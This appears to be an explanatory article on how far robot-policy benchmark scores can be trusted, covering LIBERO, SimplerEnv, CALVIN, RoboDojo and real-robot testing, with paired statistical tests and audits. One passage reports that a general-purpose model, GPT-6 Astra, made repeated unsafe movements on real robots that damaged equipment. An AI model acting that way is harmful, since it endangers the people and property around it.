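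A few robotics papers report paired outcomes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* reports them for 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the harder variant of LIBERO. When the camera moved, one version of its new method completed 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline completed, which gives a Z of 6.9. For another version, the counts were 31 and 28, which gives a Z of 0.4.

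### What published averages can prove

Most papers give only averages, so Jiang and colleagues calculated two thresholds for judging a gain from averages alone. A gain below the lower threshold can't be significant however the failures are arranged, while a gain above the upper one is significant under any arrangement.

A gain is easiest to establish when the new policy fails only on episodes where the old one also failed. D then equals L, so Z is √L, and three extra successes are enough (√3 = 1.73). On a suite of 500 episodes, that is a gain of 0.6 points. A gain is hardest to establish when the policies share no failures, because D is then the sum of both policies' failures. If the old policy failed 15 times, the new one can fail at most 7 times, because 8 / √22 is 1.71 while 7 / √23 is only 1.46. That is a gain of 1.6 points. In this example, if the gain is between 0.6 and 1.6 points,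 we can't tell from the average success rates alone whether it is statistically significant.

The thresholds depend on the size of the test and how much room is left for improvement. SimplerEnv reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation, so researchers can test policies trained on real recordings. RoboCasa has kitchen tasks in program-generated scenes. RoboTwin 2.0 has tasks for two-armed robots, with many random variations in objects and surroundings. The table applies the formulas to typical tests on each benchmark.

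| Test | Old policy's score | Never significant below | Always significant from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one suite, 500 episodes | 97% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| LIBERO, one suite, 500 episodes | 80% | 0.6 points | 4.6 points |
| SimplerEnv, 96 episodes | 75% | 3.1 points | 11.5 points |
| RoboCasa, 1,200 episodes | 50% | 0.3 points | 4.8 points |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 5,000 episodes | 70% | 0.1 points | 1.8 points |

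The lower threshold is lenient because the formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small counts. A fair coin lands heads three times in three tosses one time in eight, so that result is not strong evidence that a coin is biased. An exact test would require five extra successes, or one percentage point on a LIBERO suite.

### How many gains pass

Jiang and colleagues applied the thresholds to papers that reported a higher score than the previous best. Using the averages alone, they could establish that the gain was significant in 19.8% of comparisons on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0.

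These shares measure how much a reader can conclude from the published numbers. The 80% of LIBERO gains without proof are not necessarily false, and the groups that reported them may have unpublished episode records that would pass the paired test.

LIBERO's share is low because the gains reported on it are small, not because the test is especially insensitive. At a score of 97%, a gain of 1.6 points is large enough to prove, while at RoboCasa's 50% the gain must be 4.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that scores on RoboCasa and RoboTwin are further apart because fewer groups have reported results on them. On SimplerEnv, the test itself is part of the problem because it has only 96 episodes.

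The shares could be too high or too low. Jiang and colleagues took the previous best result from each new paper, so a paper that left out the strongest rival could show a larger gain. Reporting the best checkpoint can also inflate the new score. If 79 papers in a month each ran a valid test at the 5% level and none had improved anything, about four would still find a significant gain by chance. However, some groups tested on freshly drawn start states, and the thresholds are stricter than necessary for them, which could make the shares too low.

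More importantly, a significant result shows that one trained policy is better than another, not that its training method is better. *LangForce* (2026) reports a rise from 97.4% to 99.4% on the Goal suite. If both policies ran the standard 500 episodes, they failed 13 and 3 times, and Z is at least 2.5 no matter how many episodes both failed, so this gain is one of the minority that can be shown to be significant from average success rates alone. But if scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a new method that was only as good as the old one would still lead by at least 2 points about 8% of the time.

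### A policy that can't read

Even a proven gain matters only if the benchmark measures something useful. Researchers often take a high LIBERO score as evidence that a policy understands instructions and benefits from pretraining on large collections of robot data. Jiang and colleagues tested this by building a policy that can't understand instructions and had no such pretraining.

Their probe has about 90 million weights. It combines DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, with a small network that outputs movements. It has no language encoder because LIBERO uses a fixed, public set of instructions. Instead, the probe replaces each instruction with a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training, so "Put the bowl on the plate" serves only as a label, like "task 7". The table compares the probe with the best published results and with OpenVLA, a widely cited model with 7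 billion weights.

| Suite | Probe, best checkpoint | Probe, last checkpoint | Best published | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 84.7% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 88.4% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% | 79.2% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 98.8% | 53.7% |

The probe comes within a point of the best result on three of the four suites when Jiang and colleagues use the checkpoints that scored best on the test, but only on Object when they use the last checkpoints. They emphasise the first result and defend choosing checkpoints this way on the grounds that LIBERO's rules allow it and any other group could do the same. Their main point holds without this choice, since the last checkpoints still average 95.1%, far above OpenVLA and about level with some policies published in 2025.

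The result doesn't show that the leading policies lack language skills. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. People who pass may be good drivers, but the test doesn't distinguish them from people who only memorised the answers.

The probe did much worse on other benchmarks. It scored about 60% on RoboTwin, where the best policies reach 96%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where they reach 79.2%. CALVIN gives the robot chains of five tasks and counts how many it completes on average. The probe completed between 3.1 and 3.9, depending on the training data, and the best policies between 4.5 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues write in their discussion that the probe matches the best results on both LIBERO and CALVIN, but by their own figures it falls short on CALVIN.

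SimplerEnv's instructions don't come from a small fixed list, so the probe did use a text encoder there. It scored 0%. A failure like this rules out only one shortcut, and a different one worked on SimplerEnv.

### Training right beside the test

Researchers usually train policies for SimplerEnv on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, so a high score seems to show that a policy can cope with the difference between real and simulated images. But SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, so a group can avoid this difficulty by training on demonstrations recorded in the simulator.

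Jiang and colleagues tested an extreme case of this. The official test has four tasks with 24 start states each. For every start state, they used a script to record five successful demonstrations with the objects moved by at most about 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-weight policy for each task on that task's 120 demonstrations, with no robot pretraining. The four policies succeeded in 91 of the 96 test episodes. X-VLA, which has 900 million weights and broad pretraining on real and simulated robots, had reported 92.

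They adjusted the script until it worked on these exact start states, so this isn't a fair comparison of two methods, and they don't present it as one. For the same reason, the 94.8% is weak evidence of how well the small policies would do anywhere else. It does show that the rules allow a near-perfect score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. They propose that SimplerEnv either restrict the training data or require each group to report how close its data is to the test.

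### Copying the demonstrations

LIBERO's training data is close to the test by design, since each task comes with 50 demonstrations of that task. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) measured how well a robot could perform by looking up similar moments in those demonstrations and copying the movements.

Their program stores about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations and the movements that followed each. During a test, it compares the current situation with all of them by camera image, arm position, instruction, elapsed time and recent history. It picks the 13 closest matches, each from a different demonstration, and averages their movements, giving closer matches more weight. It uses pretrained encoders for the images and text but trains no policy.

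The lookup succeeded in 91.7% of episodes on the official test. The best of nine public vision-language-action models, π0.5, scored 97.7% in the same study, and three of the nine scored below the lookup. Copying only the closest match lowered the success rate to 78.6%, and storing only a tenth of the demonstrations lowered it to 77.4%. Ignoring the instruction lowered the success rate by 27.1 points. That fits the probe's result, because several LIBERO tasks can share a scene, so a policy has to identify its task even if it doesn't have to interpret the words.

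The trained models also stayed close to the demonstrations. Grachev and colleagues compared the movements of eight models with the lookup's predictions in the same situations, and five of the models matched those predictions more closely than held-out demonstrations did. Imitation learning is meant to produce this behavior, but the result means that LIBERO rarely requires anything else, and only the last few points separate the models from a lookup table.

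### Redrawing the test and moving the blocks

When hundreds of groups tune their policies on one test, the policies may become too specialised to it. Jiang and colleagues checked whether policies had overfitted to the particular start states in the official list, or to the narrow range of situations those states come from.

To check whether years of reusing the same test had inflated scores, they generated new LIBERO start states with the same program and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. One policy's score went from 97.8% to 97.2%, another's from 97.3% to 97.6%, and π0.5's from 97.6% to 97.4%, all within the margin of error. New task sequences on CALVIN changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks. The results show no sign of inflation, at least for these policies.

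New start states from the same program can't show whether the range of start positions is too narrow. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues measured how far apart LIBERO's start positions are. In the Object suite, the task definitions allow the target object to start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm square, but the positions in the official files cover much less of it.

Results on CALVIN were very different when the range of the blocks' starting positions changed. In the benchmark's most common test, policies train in three table scenes and are tested in a fourth. The blocks can start anywhere within a range during training but always start in the same places in the test. Jiang and colleagues drew new test positions from the training range and changed nothing else.

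| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, new positions | Full chains, official | Full chains, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

They point out that the newer policies lost more in absolute terms, but all three lost a similar share of the tasks they had completed (25%, 23% and 21%). These figures give little reason to think that newer policies are more specialised than older ones. The order of the three policies did not change, so the official test ranked them correctly even though it overstated how well they work.

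Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting because the new positions all lie within the training range. But some of these positions may be harder, for example because a block is difficult to reach. Running the same comparison in the three training scenes, or with a scripted expert, would help separate the two explanations.

The SimplerEnv tests involved three changes to a task in which the robot stacks a green block on a yellow one. Each score comes from 288 episodes.

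| Policy | Official test | Random positions | Yellow on green | Blocks start on other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 31.3% |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 38.9% | 47.6% | 27.4% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| CogACT | 20.8% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

The success rates of the two weaker policies fell most when the instruction or the positions changed. The two stronger policies handled both changes but failed much more often when the blocks started on top of other blocks. A single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so these policies may have learned to act as if every block lies on the table. An average score would have hidden this difference between the weaker and stronger policies.

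The argument that these changes stay within the training data is weaker here. Of the 53,192 training demonstrations, 41 stack green on yellow and 30 do the reverse. The new condition is nearly as common as the official one, but both are so rare that a policy could fail at either from a lack of relevant data as easily as from overfitting.

### LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus

Two groups had already made harder versions of LIBERO in 2025. One of these, LIBERO-Pro, restyles the objects, swaps their positions, rewords the instruction or asks for an unseen task in a familiar scene (*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, 2026). The standard procedure is to run 200 episodes for each combination of task suite and change, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026). The original paper, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), concludes that LIBERO scores above 90%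 largely reflect rote memorisation.

LIBERO-Plus makes seven kinds of change. The original paper, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), gives results for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA that averages 97.1% on ordinary LIBERO:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT's success rate |
|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 88.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% |
| Image noise | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 74.2% |
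| Camera position | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% |
| All changes | 69.6% |

This is more informative than a single score because it shows which changes hurt the policy's performance. A group with a fixed camera and variable lighting could see that this policy might be usable, while a group that moves the camera could see that it probably isn't.

Jiang and colleagues agree that scores fall on these benchmarks but don't accept the fall as proof of overfitting. A new camera position lies outside the training data, so a policy that fails there may generalise poorly, which is a weakness but not the same as having specialised to a test. Their LIBERO result also counts against the strongest memorisation claim, since policies that had memorised the official start states should have done worse on new ones. The result doesn't rule out a looser kind of memorisation, in which a policy has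 learned a standard movement for each task and adjusts it slightly.

The gap has since narrowed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a model that scores 98.2% on ordinary LIBERO, a drop of about 10 points compared with 27 for OpenVLA-OFT. The model trained only on the official demonstrations, without large-scale robot pretraining. It still had trouble with new camera positions and large changes in layout.

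A high score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't prove understanding either. Grachev and colleagues ran their lookup, which copies old movements, on 420 LIBERO-Plus variants. It succeeded in 82.4% of them, a higher rate than seven of the nine trained models. Its score also dropped less from ordinary LIBERO than any of theirs did, by 9.3 points compared with 12.2 for π0.5. With so few variants, each score has a standard error of around 2 points, so the lookup's exact rank is uncertain, but it clearly did better than several models with billions of weights. LIBERO-Plus often changes what the camera sees more than what the arm has to do, and in those cases a good match to an old demonstration is enough.

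Other groups continue to build replacements. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests are often limited or misleading because they don't capture complex changes in conditions.

### Running the same policy again

Comparing two policies also assumes that each would score roughly the same if tested again. To check how repeatable individual episodes are, Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on ten LIBERO tasks with the same weights, seed, start state and type of graphics card, but on machines with different processors. Repeated runs on the same machine matched exactly, but between machines the simulator's internal state differed in all ten tasks. In five of them, the camera images and the robot's actions also differed.

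In one task, they traced how this happened. After the first step, the simulator's state differed between two runs by too little to change the image. Contact between the gripper, a bowl and the table then amplified the difference. The images diverged at step 54 and the actions at step 58, and at step 88 only one run registered success. The same feedback turned small errors into different driving in CARLA, but here the cause was rounding in the processor, not the policy.

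Jiang and colleagues therefore ask other groups to follow the same procedure and get a score within the range expected from chance, not to reproduce every episode. In the *WorldToken* repeats on RoboCasa, a policy's scores typically spanned 1.4 points, less than the roughly 2.3 points expected from three independent sets of 1,150 episodes at a 50% success rate. Repeating the same scenes therefore removes some of the noise but not all of it. In the worst case, a single policy scored 61.0%, 57.0% and 60.0%. Of the ten policies trained on the largest dataset, eight averaged between 57.8% and 61.2%, so one unlucky test could move a policy from the top of that group to the bottom.

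Scores can differ much more between research groups. Grachev and colleagues tested publicly released versions of several well-known policies, whose published LIBERO scores appear in *Beyond Which* and *PLaW-VLA*.

| Policy | Published average | Average in Grachev and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 97.7% | +0.8 |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 94.5% | −3.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 90.6% | +5.1 |
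| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 82.2% | −6.6 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 71.9% | −22.3 |

With 2,000 episodes, chance in the rollouts could explain the difference for π0.5 but not the others. The published scores could still be correct, because the released weights may come from a different training run and the software may differ too. But most of these differences are several times larger than the gains that put a new policy at the top of the leaderboard, and a group that copies an old score from a paper instead of running the policy can't notice such a difference.

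### What the benchmarks are still good for

Jiang and colleagues still consider the five benchmarks useful for trying out ideas quickly, finding bugs and comparing a policy with a group's own earlier versions. In these uses, the group controls the training data, the software and the choice of checkpoint, so most of the problems found in the audit don't arise. For example, a drop in LIBERO score from 97% to 60% after a code change is a clear sign of a problem, whatever LIBERO measures.

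The auditors object to treating a small lead over someone else's published score as progress for the field. They suggest that authors cite the audit when they would rather report results on a stronger benchmark, and that reviewers cite it when a paper presents a small gain as important. The developers of the five benchmarks don't appear to have published a reply. LIBERO's developers would have a reasonable defence, since other researchers turned their test of lifelong learning into a general ranking of robot policies.

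For future benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues recommend more varied objects and scenes, and a stated minimum gain that counts as an improvement. They wanted to check directly whether benchmark rankings match rankings on real tasks, but no agreed set of real tasks exists, and retraining every policy on the same demonstrations would take too much computing. Their simpler checks covered only a few policies because most groups don't release both their trained weights and their evaluation code.

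Their easiest recommendation to follow is that groups publish the outcome of every episode. For LIBERO, that is a file of 2,000 ones and zeros for each policy. With two such files, any reader could run the paired test. They could see, for example, whether a policy with a one-point lead on a 500-episode suite won all five of the episodes where only one policy succeeded, or 15 of 25.

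## RoboDojo and the step from simulated scores to real robots

OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO episodes but averaged 0.02% on RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots that appeared in July 2026. X-VLA fell from 98.1% to 6.5%. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks, and ten of those policies on 18 tasks with real robots. The best of the 30 succeeded in 8.8% of simulated episodes, while experts steering the same simulated robot succeeded in 76%, so the benchmark has plenty of room to separate good policies from bad ones. But its ranking depends on which tasks it contains, and its simulated scores matter mainly if they carry over to real robots.

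RoboDojo divides its simulated tasks into five categories. In the 12 generalization tasks, half of the episodes have new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. The eight precision tasks, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes, leave little room for error. The eight long-horizon tasks take many steps, and the six memory tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier. Policies train on 100 demonstrations of each of these 34 tasks. The eight open tasks have no demonstrations, so a policy has to recombine skills from other tasks to follow a new instruction.

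Each policy runs 50 episodes per task, and its official score is the average of its five category averages. Some of the rules address problems with LIBERO. To get a verified place on the leaderboard, a group must report results from three seeds, pass a check on hidden start layouts, and release its trained policy and code.

### A general-purpose model in first place

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that takes text and images, in September 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected it to RoboDojo without fine-tuning it for robots. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of both arms, and replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Planning software with no learned parts then moved the arms there.

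Astra averaged 22.5%, ahead of all 40 policies then on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%. With 2,100 episodes for Astra and at least as many for DM0.5, the gap is about two and a half to three standard errors, so luck in the episodes probably doesn't explain it. The older GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9% with the same planning software, so the software doesn't explain the gap either.

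The table gives success rates in per cent for Astra, DM0.5 and the next-best policy, GalaxeaVLA G0.5.

| Category | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long-horizon | 8 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Open | 8 | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Official average | 42 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

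Astra did best on tasks that require knowledge and tolerate imprecise movements. It succeeded in 60% of episodes at arranging number tiles to form the largest number, while no public policy exceeded 5%. It never succeeded at inserting tubes, while DM0.5 succeeded in 59% of episodes. Astra also succeeded in 60% of episodes at pushing a T-shaped block into place, compared with 0.7% for the best public policy, so knowledge doesn't fully explain its results.

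The comparison wasn't quite equal. Astra's instructions included RoboDojo's documentation of each task and its scoring stages, and nobody reran the other policies with that text. But Astra had no demonstrations to learn from, unlike the other policies.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra one demonstration of the same task in a different layout. Over 340 matched episodes, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. With the written description, 18 episodes changed from failure to success and 52 from success to failure. The paired test from the LIBERO audit gives a Z of 4.1 for that difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With images and gripper positions, the counts were 31 and 48, for a borderline Z of 1.9.

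### Changing the weights

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* argues that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra fails might have put another model first. The table shows averages recalculated from the published category scores under other weightings, to check how much the ranking depends on the mix of tasks.

| Weighting | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
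|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories equally (official) | **22.5** | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| All 42 tasks equally | **22.5** | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| Without open tasks | 20.4 | **23.7** | 18.2 |
| Without generalization tasks | 20.5 | **21.4** | 15.4 |
| Without memory tasks | **18.4** | 12.3 | 16.8 |
| Precision and long-horizon tasks only | 6.1 | 18.1 | **26.3** |

Each of the three ranks first under some weighting of the tasks, and changing only a few tasks can change their order. If RoboDojo replaced two open tasks, picking up a named object and aligning blocks, with two that neither Astra nor DM0.5 could do, Astra's lead over DM0.5 would shrink from 3.1 points to 0.1. Replacing the equation-solving task as well would put DM0.5 ahead.

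The right weighting depends on what the robot is for. A factory that needs a robot to insert tubes should care about precision, and someone who wants a robot to follow unfamiliar instructions should care about the open tasks. According to Understanding Robots, the leaderboard's maintainers have since separated agent-based systems like Astra from specialised robot policies, which is why Astra's lead was brief. This makes the comparison tidier, but the order of the specialised policies still depends on the weights.

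How high a policy scores also depends on the mix of tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) covers ten RoboDojo tasks. π0.5's official success rate is 6.9%, but reweighting its published results to match those ten tasks raises it to 15.7%.

Astra's lead was much larger on RoboLab, NVIDIA's simulated manipulation benchmark. It succeeded in 74.8% of episodes when it worked in a continuing coding session and 66.3% when it chose movements directly, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised policy on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The article also reports that the coding version cost about $36 per completed task and that the direct version took about 19 seconds per decision, while specialised policies need milliseconds.

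### What a success rate hides

In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to pick the game tile that matches its opponent's. Astra chose the right tile in an episode that Zhang and colleagues describe, yet it scored zero on the task over 50 episodes. A policy that couldn't recognise the tiles would also score zero, so the success rate alone doesn't show that Astra needs better control rather than better perception.

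RoboDojo also awards partial credit for completing stages of a task. This helps show how far a policy got, but not why it got no further. Chen and colleagues had to watch episodes to learn that many policies carried on with the insertion movement after failing to align a key. Averaging the scores can also hide how far each run got. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives a run on a real robot 0.25 if the object slips, 0.5 for a successful grasp, 0.75 if only the release fails and 1 for completing the task. An average of 0.5 could mean that every run stopped after the grasp, or that half were perfect and half never touched the object. Publishing the number of runs that ended at each stage would distinguish these cases.

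NVIDIA says RoboLab's analysis tools show how well a policy does, and when and why it fails. But the RoboLab leaderboard consists largely of success counts, such as 98 of 420 for π0-FAST in one group of episodes, so readers need the analysis behind them to diagnose failures.

After each movement, the software connecting Astra to RoboDojo reported how far the gripper was from its target, a simple record that helps explain failures. If the gripper reached the target but missed the object, the model had chosen the wrong target, whereas if it stopped well short, the movement itself had failed.

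Researchers can also disturb one part of the system at a time, as DERAIL's small tasks do for learning algorithms. Zhang and colleagues chose eight layouts because Astra had picked up the right object in them, then repeated them with different disturbances. Astra succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in three with only one wrist camera, and in three with random errors averaging 10 cm in every movement. Smaller drops are harder to interpret. Astra succeeded in six with mirrored images, but its usual success rate on this task was 84%, so it might also have failed once or twice without any disturbance.

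Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. The model was the same, so the original 50% partly measured the control software.

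### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

Ten of RoboDojo's policies have both simulated and real scores. On the real robots, π0.5 came first with 23 successes in 180 trials (12.8%), while human operators succeeded every time. The rank correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.63, but it falls to 0.27 without the two policies that almost always failed in both settings.

InternVLA-A1 changed rank the most, from eighth of ten in simulation to second on real robots. But 11 of its 13 real successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. Without those tasks it would have two successes, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would be second with five. The real ranking therefore also depends on the task mix. It is noisy too. X-VLA, which fell from second to fifth, had six real successes to InternVLA-A1's 13, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

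These results can't show how accurate the simulator is, because Chen and colleagues chose not to match the real tasks to the simulated ones. Two of the three real robot types don't appear in the simulation. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with the ranking from RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. But you couldn't tell from even a perfect match in rank whether the best policy succeeds 30% or 80% of the time.

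Simulation also leaves out the consequences of a bad movement. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real robots after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. No simulated score had indicated this risk of damage. Of the 33 trials they kept, one was a full success, but these trials are a selected sample and can't give a reliable success rate.

### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

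Badithela and colleagues proposed a way to use a simulator without assuming that it is accurate. Their method, SureSim, estimates a policy's average real score in three steps:

1. Run the policy on a modest number of real scenes, and recreate each scene in the simulator.
2. Run it on many more simulated scenes and take the average.
3. Add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired scenes.

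For example, a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate was tested on many other objects. In 60 paired scenes, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulated scores were too low by 0.058 on average. The average over 700 further simulated objects was 0.174. Adding 0.058 to that gives an estimated real-world score of about 0.23.

The many simulated runs make the simulated average precise, but the correction still comes from only 60 pairs. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

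Var(real − simulated) / n

where n is the number of pairs. Using the real runs alone gives Var(real) / n. The simulator therefore helps only if the difference within a pair varies less than the real score does.

Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time both in reality and in simulation. Each outcome then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the paired outcomes are uncorrelated, the variances add up to 0.42, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 8.4 points with 60 pairs. The 60 real runs alone would give 5.9 points, so using the simulator makes the estimate worse even though its average is right. The two standard errors are equal at a correlation of 0.5, and at 0.8 the corrected estimate's standard error falls to 3.7 points.

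The same thing happened in one of the experiments. The table's standard errors for 60 pairs come from the published variances and leave out the small extra error from a limited number of simulated runs.

| Policy and scenes | Correlation in pairs | Real runs alone (points) | Corrected estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, varied objects | 0.70 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| π0, four start positions | 0.59 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
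| π0, three easier start positions | −0.05 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the variance was 0.014 for the real scores and 0.029 for the differences, so the corrected estimate from 60 pairs was only as precise as one from 29 real runs alone. The policy's real scores averaged 0.98, which left almost no variation for a simulator to predict.

If the scenes are a fair sample, SureSim's interval contains the true average with the stated probability, however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator widens the interval, which wastes effort but doesn't make the result misleading. In the two cases with a useful correlation, SureSim needed 20 to 25% fewer real runs to produce an equally narrow interval.

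A hedged version limits the waste by combining SureSim's interval with one from the real runs alone. Both need a higher confidence level for the combination to keep its guarantee. For a 90% combined interval, the real-only interval must be at 97.5%, which makes it about 36% wider than an ordinary 90% interval, assuming a normal distribution. With no correlation, the unhedged interval would be about 44% wider than the one from real runs alone, so the hedge helps only a little. Comparing the two variances in a small pilot before running thousands of simulations would protect better.

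The guarantee also depends on the extra simulated scenes resembling the paired ones. For π0 with four start positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the additional ones, which came from a different collection. The corrected estimate is about 0.78, while the real average was 0.825. If the additional objects were harder, the correction can't remove that error, because no real runs used them.

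### Four seeds on a real arm

Testing only on real robots avoids the simulator's errors and can be quicker than its reputation suggests. Chen and colleagues ran 180 real trials of π0.5 in 3.4 hours. But Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half for 160 trials of two general-purpose models on six robots. RoboArena shares the testing among volunteers, who compare pairs of policies, but some teams didn't finish their assigned evaluations, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies with few trials.

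Testing on real robots doesn't remove the variation between training runs. On the low-cost arm from Cowling's experiments, one model was trained on 50 demonstrations with four different seeds, and the resulting policies succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. If the four policies were equally good, counts this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the policies probably differed in quality.

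The average is 52.5%, but with four seeds its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 98%. A group that trained only one seed would have reported 30% with the first or 90% with the second. A standard test comparing those seeds' 3 and 9 successes gives a p-value of 0.02, so someone who thought the results came from two different methods would have concluded that one method was better.

Repeating the trials doesn't reveal this problem. Chen and colleagues tested three policies on the real robots three times each, and the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. This suggests that the test gives consistent results, but they had trained each policy with only one seed per robot type.

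On a physical arm, it therefore makes sense to spread a fixed number of trials over more training seeds. After allowing for chance in the rollouts, the four counts suggest a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 25 points. With four seeds and ten trials each, the standard error is about 14 points. Running 100 trials per seed would lower it only to about 13. Spreading the original 40 trials over ten seeds, with four trials each, would lower it to about 10. Training the extra seeds takes computer time, but nobody has to reset objects for it.
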